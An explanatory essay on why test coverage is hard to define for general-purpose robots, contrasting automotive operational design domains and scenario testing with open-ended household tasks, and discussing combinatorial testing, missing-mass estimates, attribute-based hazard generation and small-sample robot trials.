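# Test coverage for general-purpose robots without a bounded operational design domain

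## Operational design domains, scenario tests and the meaning of coverage

Test coverage is the share of a defined set of situations that a product's tests have exercised. Makers of automated vehicles can estimate it by comparing their tests with a description, written in advance, of where and when each vehicle will drive. General-purpose robots have no such description because they accept open-ended instructions and work in places their makers have never seen. A maker can run thousands of tests on one of these robots and still be unable to calculate coverage, because there is no defined set of situations to compare them with. Cars are the easiest way to understand the problem because vehicle engineers have published standards for most of the steps.

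### The operational design domain

The written description is the operational design domain, or ODD. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which sets out the industry's levels of driving automation, defines it as the operating conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function". These can include weather, geography, time of day and road or traffic features. Examples in *J3016* include a driverless vehicle that may operate only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph, and a truck that carries parts by day over a fixed set of roads from a fenced port to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

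A robotaxi has a larger domain of the same kind. Suppose a company confines its cars to one mapped district of a city, to speeds of 50 km/h or less, and to dry weather or light rain, at any hour. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), international standard 34503, provides a format for writing down such limits. It sorts conditions into scenery, such as junctions and lanes; environmental conditions, such as rain and lighting; and dynamic elements, meaning other traffic and the vehicle itself. Boundaries should also be measurable. If a car can handle only light rain, its ODD should give a figure, such as the standard's own example of less than 2.5 mm per hour. Conditions can also depend on each other, as when a car may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain.

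One rule in the standard matters a good deal for robots. If a maker includes a broad condition in the ODD, such as a zone, the ODD also includes everything within it unless the maker explicitly excludes it.

Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from a University of York programme on the safety of autonomous systems, gives two technical reasons for limiting the conditions in which a vehicle operates. Sensors and their software work less well in some conditions, such as when bright sun strikes a camera at a low angle. The vehicle's own performance also varies, since water or ice on the road changes its stopping distance. If a maker cannot demonstrate safety within the conditions it first wrote down, Hawkins advises considering further restrictions. The vehicle must also detect when the conditions no longer hold, and then reach a safe state or hand control to a person.

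No one claims that these descriptions are complete. Hawkins reviews several published lists of ODD conditions and finds that none is guaranteed to be complete. He also warns that a condition missing from the ODD may be missing from the whole safety assessment. ISO concedes in its standard that, in practice, no ODD will capture everything that happens where the vehicle drives. A robotaxi's coverage figure is therefore a share of the conditions its engineers thought to list, which don't include everything the vehicle could encounter.

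### From domain to test cases

A scenario describes a situation and how it unfolds, in enough detail for engineers to run it as a test. Unlike an ODD, it includes a sequence of events. An ODD might contain streets with parked cars, and a scenario adds the people and vehicles on such a street, what each of them does, and what triggers their actions. ASAM, a standards association for the vehicle industry, notes in its concept paper on ODDs that the types of scenario a vehicle may meet depend on its ODD.

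Scenario-based testing runs roughly as follows, with a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car as the example.

1. Engineers describe the domain. The robotaxi's district has kerbside parking and people on foot, so both go into the ODD.
2. They derive scenario types by combining conditions with behaviours. A street with parked cars, a pedestrian who crosses and a robotaxi that ought to give way together make one type.
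3. They choose the parameters that could change the outcome and give each a range.
4. They pick concrete cases, each with a single value for every parameter.
5. They run the cases, many of them in simulation and some with real vehicles, and score each against a criterion such as stopping short of the pedestrian.
6. They compare the finished tests with the ODD and report coverage.

ISO classes scenarios as functional, abstract, logical or concrete, in order of increasing detail. Deriving scenarios from an operational design domain (ODD) can be fairly mechanical. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) pairs 21 driving behaviours with ODD parameters, and each pairing yields a family of scenarios with its own pass and fail criteria. Testing should also cover conditions outside the ODD, for instance to check that the car does not start a driverless trip in them.

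For the pedestrian, the third step might produce the following ranges, again invented for illustration.

| Parameter | Range | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 20 to 50 km/h, in steps of 5 | 7 |
| Speed of the pedestrian | 1 to 3 m/s, in steps of 0.5 | 5 |
| Distance ahead at which the pedestrian appears | 10 to 40 m, in steps of 5 | 7 |
| Road surface | dry, wet | 2 |
| Light | day, night | 2 |

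The parameters are included because they can change the result. A car's stopping distance is roughly *d = vt + v²/2a*, where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before it brakes and *a* its deceleration. At 50 km/h, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 8 m/s² on a dry road, the car stops in about 19 metres. If water on the road cuts the deceleration to 5 m/s², it needs about 26. If a pedestrian appears 25 metres ahead, the car can therefore stop in time on the dry road but not on the wet one, even with everything else unchanged. A good system might avoid this by slowing down beside the row of parked cars before anyone appears, and a wet-road test would reveal whether it does.

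### What a coverage figure means

Multiplying the values in the table gives 7 × 5 × 7 × 2 × 2 = 980 concrete cases. A team that has run 735 of them has covered 75% of this scenario type at this spacing. Adding snow as a third road surface raises the number of cases to 1,470, and the same 735 tests then cover 50%. Coverage therefore can't be calculated until someone has defined the set of cases. Only the ODD can settle whether that set includes snow, which it would not for a robotaxi that never runs in snow.

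*Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026), an article from the self-driving company Nuro, presents coverage as validation of the company's ODD and shows a synthetic scene generated from a written description to fill a gap. Because the article is a company's account of its own work, it is weak evidence of how safe the vehicles are, but it does illustrate that engineers can find a gap only if they already have a list of situations to cover. A company could also start from driving it has already recorded. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* proposes labelling stretches of that driving by behaviour and conditions to compute how much of the list the fleet has already met, but leaves this as future work.

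A high coverage figure can still mislead if the tests include cases in the wrong proportions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about three to four, the classifier would be right 90.7% of the time. Both testers covered both animals, but neither measured the accuracy a customer would experience, because their samples didn't match the frequencies in the field.

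Wiesbrock concludes that tests of a learned system need to be complete with respect to the ODD and representative of it. Representative tests require an operational profile, which is how often each kind of task and situation occurs in use. Our 980 pedestrian cases aren't weighted by frequency, so a wet night counts as much as a dry afternoon. Equal weighting is sensible for finding failures, but we can't use it to predict how often the fleet will have one.

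### The unknown and unsafe part

A car can be dangerous even when every component works as specified. Its camera may be intact and its software free of ordinary bugs, yet it may fail to detect a person in a dark coat at night. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) addresses this kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It covers hazards caused by an inadequate specification or by performance too poor for the situation, while a separate standard covers broken electronics.

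The method divides scenarios by whether the engineers have identified them and whether they can lead to hazardous behaviour. The resulting areas below come from *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025), and the pedestrian example illustrates them.

- Area 1 is known and not hazardous: the pedestrian appears at 25 metres on a dry road, and the car stops in time.
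- Area 2 is known and hazardous: the same pedestrian on a wet road, once a test has shown that the car does not stop.
- Area 3 is unknown and hazardous. Any example given in advance is a slight cheat, but before anyone had thought of dark coats at night, they sat here.
- Area 4 is unknown and not hazardous: odd situations that nobody listed and that the car would handle anyway.

Engineers want to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. For the known hazards in Area 2, they can improve the sensor, lower the permitted speed or take the condition out of the ODD. They can't design a remedy for an unknown hazard in Area 3 until someone finds it, and if testing doesn't, people on the road will be the first to discover it. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes how scenarios move between areas for navigation software in simulation. When a generated layout leads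 the software to break a safety boundary, the framework flags an Area 3 scenario. The engineers then treat it as Area 2, develop a mitigation, and move it to Area 1 once they can show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Searching in this way shrinks Area 3 one discovery at a time, but it does not show how much is left. Engineers need to estimate that as a probability. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes the standard as based on proof that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and that it is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unknown and unsafe ones. The second claim is harder to prove, and a list of known scenarios cannot prove it. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard recommends exploring real-world scenarios and testing fleets over long periods, and it requires monitoring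 in the field after release.

Even these four areas depend on the ODD, because Patel and colleagues describe them as dividing up the scenarios within it. A robotaxi company can drive its cars around its own district for months and learn something about what it has missed, because the district, the speeds and the weather limits stay fixed. Those limits bound the unknown scenarios, even though nobody has seen them all.

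### A robot told to clean the kitchen

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) defines a generalist robot as one that takes a task instruction, for example in ordinary language, and sensor readings such as vision and touch, and acts to change the world. A general-purpose robot is a generalist robot whose maker has not seen the places where it will work. The robot's policy is the learned program that turns camera images, other sensor readings and the instruction into movements. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes recent policies, known as vision-language-action models, that can each carry out a broad range of handling tasks.

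Developers frequently build these policies on language or vision-language models trained on internet-scale data. Sinha and colleagues note that the roboticists who do so often cannot see all of that data. A maker in that position cannot simply use its own training records to list what the robot has learned to attempt.

One of their examples is the instruction "clean the kitchen". The person who gives it also expects, without saying so, that the robot won't mix bleach with ammonia. Similar hazards include serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, and leaving a blanket on a space heater. None of these shows up as a collision or excessive force, and the robot's movements could be flawless. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) lists further difficulties that set homes apart from laboratories and factory floors: visual variety, ambiguous instructions,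 long handling sequences and untrained users.

The six steps are hard to apply to this robot, starting with the first. The maker can specify the domain as "homes", but under a rule like the one in ISO 34503, that would include everything found in any home except what the maker thought to exclude. The second step needs a set of behaviours to cross with the conditions, but this robot's behaviours depend on instructions that users have not yet given. For the third step, the maker must know which quantities matter. Distance and speed were natural choices for the pedestrian, but for the bleach, the relevant facts may be which bottles are under the sink and what somebody wiped up with the cloth an hour ago. Sinha and colleagues call it extremely challenging to define a set of states that captures both the physical layout of a scene and its meaning. They also consider it infeasible to enumerate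 the long tail of such constraints, the many situations that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of what a robot meets.

The middle step of the method works better. Once an engineer has thought of a scene, such as a glass standing near the edge of a worktop, she can vary the glass's position, its weight and the lighting, and run the cases much as she would for the pedestrian. These tests find real faults and are worth doing. Scoring them is sometimes awkward because people disagree about what counts as a clean kitchen, though they can agree on whether a glass is broken. The last step is a problem again, because turning a count of ten thousand kitchen tests into coverage requires a total that nobody has written down. The operational profile is also missing, at least until the robots have been in use for some time.

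Driving has a category close to this, SAE International's Level 5, which covers systems with no ODD limits that can drive on any road a typically skilled person could reasonably manage. ISO describes the ODD of such a system as unlimited and intends its standard mainly for Levels 3 and 4, where the ODD has limits. But a Level 5 car would still have one job, on roads, among people who mostly follow traffic rules, whereas a general-purpose robot has no fixed job or place. People disagree about whether this makes meaningful coverage impossible or only much more expensive.

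A maker with no bounded domain to measure its tests against can respond in three ways. It can restrict deployment by limiting where the robot works, what people may ask of it, or how much force, speed and load it can use, so that there is again a bounded domain to test. It can fit a novelty monitor, a program that raises an alarm when the situation or the robot's behaviour is unlike what developers calibrated the monitor on, and pair it with a fallback such as stopping, putting down the load or calling a person. Or it can argue for safety statistically, from the hours a fleet has worked without a harmful event, rather than from a list of tested situations.

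## Counting arguments for and against reachable coverage

Whether tests can ever cover a general-purpose robot depends partly on how many situations there are, how many of them a test team can run, and how much the team can infer from one result about the rest. Sceptics and optimists can agree on most of these numbers and still disagree about which situations need their own test.

### The argument that coverage is out of reach

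The sceptical argument has four premises.

1. Tasks are open-ended, because users choose the instructions.
2. Places are open-ended, because homes and workplaces differ from each other and change from day to day.
3. Danger often lies in a combination of things that are harmless separately, or in something that happened earlier.
4. A pass in one combination does not imply a pass in the next.

Sceptics conclude that any set of tests a maker can afford will miss most of the combinations that matter, and that passing them will reveal little about the combinations left out.

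*ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for deriving robot safety requirements automatically, starts from the open-endedness of tasks. In a conventional hazard analysis, engineers list a machine's functions and ask how each one could hurt somebody. A robot that takes free-form instructions has no such list, and Chen and colleagues describe its ODD as "effectively infinite". They also give an example of how combinations create danger. A robot is carrying hot soup when a child darts across its path, and it brakes so hard that the soup spills over the child. The same robot might pass one test in which it carries soup through an empty room and another in which it stops for a child while carrying nothing.

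Whether an action is safe can also depend on what happened earlier or what else is going on. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a container that is no longer safe to grip in the same way because somebody loosened its lid earlier in the task. Turning off a building's electricity is safe during scheduled maintenance but dangerous at other times, even though the robot's movements are identical. They add that when a violation depends on the meaning of a scene, the harm tends to come longer after the mistake. A tester who ends the run once the robot has put a blanket down neatly on a heater will therefore record a success before any harm has occurred.

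An infinite set of situations is manageable if engineers can sort it into groups whose members behave alike. A car's speed can take infinitely many values between 20 and 50 km/h, but engineers are content to test seven of them, because a car that stops in time at 30 and at 35 will almost certainly stop at 32. The sceptic's argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that a pass in one situation doesn't carry over to others, which Sinha and Chen support with examples rather than measurements. If no pass carried over, testing would be useless even for cars, while a few dozen kitchen tests would be enough if every pass did. Real policies fall somewhere between these extremes, and counting situations can't determine where.

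### Twelve factors with six values each

Suppose a test team describes a kitchen task with twelve factors, such as the object, how full it is, the clutter on the worktop, the lighting, who else is in the room and how the user phrases the request. If each factor has six possible values, there are 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, combinations. At one test a minute, the team would need more than 4,000 years to run them all.

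The usual reply comes from combinatorial testing, in which engineers cover every small combination, such as pairs or triples of values, instead of every full one. Each test sets all twelve factors at once, so it covers 66 pairs of values. Any two factors have 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs of values, and one test can include only one of those, so the team needs at least 36 tests to cover every pair. By the same reasoning, it needs at least 6³ = 216 tests to cover every triple.

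| Factors combined | Combinations of values to cover | Fewest possible tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,376 | 36 |
| 3 | 47,520 | 216 |
| 4 | 641,520 | 1,296 |
| 5 | 6,158,592 | 7,776 |
| 6 | 43,110,144 | 46,656 |
| 12 | 2,176,782,336 | 2,176,782,336 |

These minimums are optimistic because some duplication between tests is unavoidable. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) estimate in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that the real number may be two or three times higher. Even then, perhaps 140,000 simulated runs would cover all six-way combinations. A thirteenth factor would multiply the full set by six, to 13 billion, but the minimum for pairs would stay at 36, and the number needed in practice grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors.

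Covering small combinations of conditions is worthwhile because most software failures seem to need only a few. Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. In 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to analyse, testing all pairs of conditions could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated failure needed four conditions. For an early web browser and web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn works, reports in *Our Research Program* that this limit of six has held across thousands of failure reports.

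This would answer the sceptic if the team knew the right factors and if only a few of them caused each failure, but both conditions are doubtful for a robot in a kitchen.

The inputs to a database form are visible on the screen, but the twelve kitchen factors are a best guess. If the cloth under the sink is clean in every test, the team could run all 2.2 billion combinations and never discover what the robot does with a cloth soaked in bleach. The team can add "what someone last wiped up" as a thirteenth factor with little extra work, but only after thinking of it. Kuhn and colleagues also restrict their claim to software whose variables have a small set of discrete values and whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. For continuous quantities, engineers have to assume that one value can stand in for its neighbours, which again raises the question of whether passes carry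 over.

The evidence on the number of conditions comes from conventional programs. A faulty line of code usually fails every time its conditions hold, so one test of those conditions is enough to expose it. A learned policy might fail in only one run out of ten with the same pair of values, in which case a test set that includes the pair once has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Combinatorial test sets also don't reflect how often each case occurs, so they aren't the representative tests that Wiesbrock calls for.

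The system most like a robot in the early evidence is the Remote Agent, planning software that ran on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human intervention. Tests of all pairs detected over 80% of two kinds of flaw in its planning but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. Kuhn and colleagues wrote that they would need many more studies to know whether the pattern applies to other kinds of software. I expect the pattern to hold for a robot's conventional parts, such as its motor controllers, but I wouldn't assume it holds for the policy.

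Running tens of thousands of tests also means running most of them in simulation. Real tests of dangerous situations are dangerous, slow and expensive, so Sinha and colleagues expect safety cases to rely on offline evaluation. They also point out that learned simulators predict poorly in situations missing from their training data. Simulated tests are therefore likely to be least trustworthy for unfamiliar combinations, which are the main reason for running so many.

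### Estimating what has not turned up yet

A maker can also use a log of what robots have encountered to estimate how much is missing from it. Two well-known methods do this.

The coupon-collector calculation gives the average number of random draws needed to collect every kind of picture card. If there are *N* equally likely kinds, the average is *N*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*). For 10,000 kinds, that is about 98,000 draws. Nearly every early draw gives a new card, but the last missing card alone takes 10,000 draws on average.

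Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, adapted this to driving, where nobody knows *N* and some scenario types are much rarer than others. They add one hypothetical undiscovered type to the known ones, assign it a probability, and simulate how many samples it would take to see every type. In one example with 45 known types, 46,561 samples give a 99% chance of seeing all of them plus a new type that makes up one scenario in 10,000. If the new type is ten times rarer, it takes 512,982 samples. The distribution is fictional, so these figures illustrate the method and are not estimates for real traffic.

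The number of samples needed to catch a missing scenario type depends on how rare that type is and hardly at all on how many types are already known. For a 95% chance of catching a type that makes up one scenario in 1,000, Hauer and colleagues needed 2,991 samples with 15 known types and 3,001 with 45. The required number is roughly three divided by the missing type's probability.

A maker therefore has to choose a frequency below which it will stop looking for situations. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) applies the same method and likewise limits its conclusion to categories above a chosen frequency. In a large fleet, the situations left out can still add up. If 10,000 robots each do 20 tasks a day, a situation that arises once in 100,000 tasks will arise twice a day on average. There may also be many such situations,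 and a thousand of them would make up 1% of the robots' tasks.

The Good–Turing estimate measures that combined share directly. Suppose a maker has logged 10,000 episodes, and 800 of them are of a type that occurs only once in the log. The chance that the next episode is of a new type is then about 800/10,000, or 8%. This is because an episode picked at random from the log has an 8% chance of being the only one of its type, and any such episode would have looked new if it had arrived last.

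Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, according to *STADS* (2018), which applies it to software testing with automatically generated inputs. The method is attractive to robot makers because they don't need to know how many types exist. It is also fairly precise when episodes are independent. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case expected squared error at about 0.61/*n*, which for 10,000 episodes means a typical error of at most 0.8 percentage points.

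The two methods can give very different impressions of the same log. If the 10,000 types were instead split into 5,000 common ones making up 99% of episodes and 5,000 rare ones sharing the last 1%, seeing every type would take about 4.5 million draws on average instead of 98,000. After 98,000 draws, the log would still lack about 4,100 types and so cover only 59% of the list, but the chance that the next episode is new would be just 0.8%. A maker could truthfully report either percentage. The 0.8% figure is more relevant to how often a customer's robot will meet something new, while the 59% figure gives a better idea of how many types remain to be found.

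Both calculations require each episode to be an independent draw from the conditions in which the robots will work, and household logs are unlikely to satisfy this. Suppose all 10,000 episodes come from 20 homes. After a few months the robots have met most of what those homes contain, few types occur only once, and the estimate falls to perhaps 1%. That is a fair estimate for the next day in the same homes, but it could be far too low for the first day in a new one. Hauer and colleagues give a similar warning about cars, that collecting more data in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal the scenarios found in mountains. A maker could partly correct for this by holding out one home at a time and counting how many of its episodes are of types absent from all the others. Even then, the result would apply only to new customers who resemble the existing ones, and people may ask for different things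 once they learn what a robot can do.

The definition of a type matters just as much. The estimate is 0% if a maker records every episode as "household task", because nothing is ever new, and 100% if it records the exact position of every object, because every episode is unique. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show the effect with data from wearable motion sensors. Sorting 1,533 short recordings by activity gave 14 states, adding sensor tilt gave 44, and adding intensity of movement gave 78. Each refinement raised the share of the data in states with too few examples. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data lay in states with fewer than five examples. The recordings came from only two people, but any dataset of fixed size would show the same pattern if it were repeatedly divided.

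No statistical rule can settle how finely to divide kitchen episodes into types. Two episodes belong in the same type if passing one makes passing the other very likely, and a maker has to learn when that holds from the robot's behaviour. New types are also not necessarily dangerous. Most of the 8% would presumably be harmless, while a familiar type such as "carry a cup" could include a rare dangerous case that nobody has tried.

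### Roads are open-ended too

One objection to the sceptical argument is that it would apply equally to cars. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, say that vehicles without a human driver operate in an open world, and criticise safety standards for concentrating on specifically identified hazards. Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of a disco ball turning up somewhere other than a dance floor. The outlet describes the variety of such edge cases as theoretically infinite. If endless odd situations made coverage meaningless, a robotaxi's coverage figure would be meaningless too, however carefully its maker had written the ODD.

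The objection is right that the difference is one of degree, since an ODD can't control what falls off a lorry. But a difference of degree can still determine what is practical. A robotaxi does one job in a fixed district, so its maker's logs come from roughly the conditions the maker wants to learn about. Complete coverage of recorded traffic is sometimes possible when the set of categories is fixed. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) reports an experiment with over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories in which coverage could reach 100% under certain conditions. The paper left whether the recorded driving was itself complete to future research.

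A single-purpose indoor robot shows how varied places affect testing when the task is fixed. Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger, in *Testing Service Robots in the Field*, followed a ten-month test campaign for a robot that disinfects rooms with ultraviolet lamps. The rooms varied and people walked through them, but the job stayed the same, so the engineers could organise their endurance tests around person detection, navigation and the disinfection routine. They grouped similar inputs to limit the number of tests. They also ran exploratory tests in which a developer tried to break the robot, and these found corner cases that the risk assessment could have missed. The engineers could still plan tests for varied places, although those tests were incomplete. Planning is harder when the tasks are open-ended, because the engineers would not have known which three functions to test.

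Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe "for a specific application in a specific operating environment". The maker of a general-purpose robot has trouble specifying either. The comparison with cars shows that testing can still be useful in an open world, but it doesn't give the robot maker a total from which to calculate coverage. It is also a reason to be more modest about coverage figures for cars.

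### Many scenarios, but perhaps few hazards

Another objection is that most of the 2.2 billion combinations are irrelevant to safety. A household robot can hurt someone in only a limited number of ways. It can crush, cut, burn, poison or trip them, start a fire, and do perhaps a dozen other things. On this view, tests should cover those harms and ignore details such as the colour of the curtains.

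This works well for some hazards. A force limit protects a person's hand whether the robot is reaching for a cup or a cushion, so the maker needn't predict which. But even a few kinds of injury can have many causes. Poisoning could involve bleach and ammonia, an unlabelled bottle, a badly washed pan or an allergy that nobody mentioned, and a force limit prevents none of these.

A calculation by Koopman (2018) shows that the benefit of testing depends heavily on the number of distinct causes of failure, even when the initial failure rate and test mileage are the same. Suppose a car meets one unsafe surprise every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles. If there are 100 equally common kinds of surprise, the developers will see each about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 equally common kinds, they will see only about 1% of them, and fixing all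 of those would improve the car from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million.

The objection assumes something like the 100-kind case, which developers can check by seeing whether their failures repeat. Koopman's billion miles would produce about 1,000 surprises in either case. With 100 kinds, almost every surprise would be of a kind that had occurred before. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 would be of a kind seen only once, and the Good–Turing estimate would give a 99% chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind. Robot makers could apply the same test to their incident records if they agreed on what counts as the same failure.

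Early results could mislead developers, because common failures show up first and repeat often, so a young product will look as if it has few causes of failure. Once developers have fixed the common failures, what remains may be mostly one-off events. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that, for this reason, a heavy tail of surprises could defeat a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing. The remaining failures can also be the worst ones. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares a severe crash to a lottery jackpot, which is unlikely to appear in an ordinary sample of tickets but matters more than all the small prizes.

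### Covering attributes instead of scenarios

The most constructive objection is that engineers could cover the properties that make objects dangerous, rather than every object. A kitchen may contain thousands of objects, but many are dangerous because they are hot, sharp, fragile, heavy or toxic. If 40 such properties were enough, they would form 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, and a maker could test them all. The maker could then measure its coverage against a known total, even for objects it had never seen.

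Chen and colleagues built ARGOS around this idea. ARGOS starts with a short task description, such as delivering hot soup while a child is playing, and works in two stages.

In the first stage, a parser picks out the important terms, and a second program matches them to an expert-written rule base. "Child" matches unpredictability and sudden sideways movement, while "delivery" matches the need to keep the load stable. A language model then looks for ways up to three of these factors could interact to cause harm, and so identifies the spilled soup. In the second stage, the model turns the hazard into a requirement engineers can test, using the robot's physical limits and safety standards such as ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots. For the soup, the requirement is to limit braking while the robot carries something hot, even when a collision is possible.

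Chen and colleagues expanded 48 seed scenarios into 365 hazard scenarios. They compared the method with a plain request to the same language model and with a request to reason step by step about the physics. Another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, scored the results from 1 to 10. Three human reviewers then scored a sample of 108 scenarios without knowing which method had produced each one. The table gives the average scores in that sample for how well the scenarios uncovered rare or hidden risks.

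| Method | Language-model judge | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 6.24 | 6.43 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 6.66 | 5.29 |
| ARGOS | 8.56 | 7.26 |

The judge and the reviewers both ranked ARGOS first. The judge was less reliable on the other two methods, where it slightly preferred step-by-step reasoning and the reviewers preferred the plain request. In one case the step-by-step version described the risk of slipping six times in different words. Chen and colleagues estimate that the judge was about 1.5 points too generous overall. This matters because they used only language-model scoring to evaluate the requirements from the second stage.

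None of these scores measures coverage. ARGOS averaged 7.81 on a second-stage measure called "physical risk coverage", but that is the judge's opinion on a ten-point scale. Nobody compared the 365 scenarios with an independent list of hazards, such as records of household accidents, to see what share of those hazards ARGOS had found, and no robot carried out any of the scenarios. The experiment is decent evidence that attributes help a language model generate more interesting hazards, and Chen and colleagues present ARGOS as an assistant for experts rather than a replacement.

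Experts also had to write the rule base, and they could have left things out. In one example, a robot holds a rose near a balloon. ARGOS detects the danger because the rules record that roses have thorns, whereas the plain method treats the rose as an ordinary obstacle and only slows the robot down. If the experts had forgotten thorns, ARGOS might have missed the danger too. Some hazards depend on the person or the time rather than on the object alone. Peanuts are dangerous to particular people, and switching off the power is dangerous at particular times. Engineers could add relations and histories to the rules, but this would lengthen the list and create many more combinations.

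Even with a complete list of attributes, engineers could not assume that the robot responds the same way to every object that shares one. They may classify a steaming pan and a bowl of soup as "hot", but the two look quite different in the policy's camera images, and it may handle one carefully and the other badly. Testing "hot" with a few objects is reasonable only if success with those objects predicts success with other hot objects. Experimenters can measure how often it does by changing the object, the room or the wording of the instruction and running the robot again.

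## Controlled trials in unfamiliar rooms and tasks

Testers can sample some conditions and reasonably guess how a robot will perform in the ones in between if its success rate falls gradually as conditions become less familiar. But if a small change takes the robot from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing, they can infer little from a pass, as the sceptical argument assumes.

Testers can estimate a robot's average success rate even if small changes in its surroundings can make it fail. A team that tested the robot in 500 homes, picked at random from those of its future customers, would get a good estimate even if the robot worked perfectly in half of them and failed in the rest. But the team couldn't predict whether it would work in a particular home outside the sample. Most experimenters test wherever they can get access instead of sampling at random, so they can apply their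 results elsewhere only if success changes gradually as conditions change.

A robot can cope with one kind of change and not another. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of robot learning, notes that a model may handle objects that look unfamiliar but still depend on the same workspace, or understand a new combination of familiar instructions but lack the physical skill to carry it out.

### How much twenty trials can show

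Somebody usually has to reset the scene by hand after each physical trial, so the number of trials is small. If a robot succeeds in 19 out of 20 trials, its observed success rate is 95%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to 99.9%.

The lower end is the true success rate *p* at which the chance of at least 19 successes in 20 trials is 2.5%. That chance is 20*p*¹⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*²⁰, which gives a *p* of about 0.75. The upper end is the rate at which the chance of at least one failure, 1 − *p*²⁰, is 2.5%, which gives a *p* of about 0.999. The same result is therefore consistent with a robot that fails one task in four and a robot that fails one in 800.

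| Successes | Trials | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 48% to 100% |
| 0 | 20 | 0% | 0% to 17% |
| 19 | 20 | 95% | 75% to 99.9% |
| 25 | 25 | 100% | 86% to 100% |
| 190 | 200 | 95% | 91% to 98% |
| 1,900 | 2,000 | 95% | 94% to 96% |

Twenty trials before a change and twenty after it are more than enough to detect a drop in success rate from 95% to zero, but far too few to establish that a robot is reliable.

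These intervals are also valid only if the trials are independent and share one success rate, so 20 trials in one kitchen only describe that kitchen. If a team tests *m* randomly chosen homes with *k* trials in each, the variance of the average success rate it measures is *σ*²/*m* + *w*/(*mk*), where *σ*² is the variance in success rates between homes and *w* is the average variance of a single trial within a home. Running more trials in the same homes reduces only the second term.

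For example, suppose a robot always succeeds in half of all homes and succeeds 60% of the time in the others, so *σ*² is 0.04 and *w* is 0.12. Ten trials in each of four homes give a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Running a thousand trials in each home only reduces it to 10 points, but spreading the original 40 trials across 40 homes reduces it to 6. Testers with a fixed budget should generally visit more rooms instead of repeating trials in the same ones.

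### Familiar chores in new homes

In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested a policy from the company Physical Intelligence in three real homes absent from its training data. Each robot had two arms, four cameras and a wheeled base. The tasks were putting dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket, with ten trials per task in each home. To compare versions of the policy more closely, the team used mock kitchens and bedrooms that were also new to the policy, added bed-making, and gave each version about 40 trials.

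The robots made consistent progress in all three homes, on jobs that often took two to five minutes. However, the scores measure completed steps, not the share of jobs finished. In the dishes task, a robot earns one point for picking up each of four dishes and another for placing it in the sink, so it could score 50% by picking up all four without placing any in the sink.

Black and colleagues also varied the number of places in the training data from 3 to 104, while keeping the number of distinct training samples equal. Average performance generally improved with more places. They also trained a control version on data from the test rooms, and it did about as well as the version trained on 104 other places. If unfamiliar rooms were causing many of the failures, the control should have done much better. Forty trials could be too few to detect a modest difference, but this is decent evidence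 that success at these four chores carries over to new rooms.

The evidence is weaker for new objects. In another test, a person named one of five objects and the robot had to pick it. Performance improved with training data from more places, but more slowly for kinds of object missing from that data than for familiar kinds. Some features of homes, such as unfamiliar drawer handles, also caused persistent trouble. A tester could therefore learn more by trying the robot on a collection of awkward handles than by testing it in another ordinary kitchen.

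All four chores were in the training data. A successor, π0.7, was also tested on new tasks. It was the newest model on Physical Intelligence's list of releases in mid-October 2026. *π0.7* (2026) describes 14 scenarios in four new kitchens and two new bedrooms. Each scenario had a sequence of three to six instructions for jobs such as tidying or wiping up a spill. The new model followed considerably more of the instructions than its predecessors. Across all the experiments, success rates were often above 90% on tasks from the training data and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

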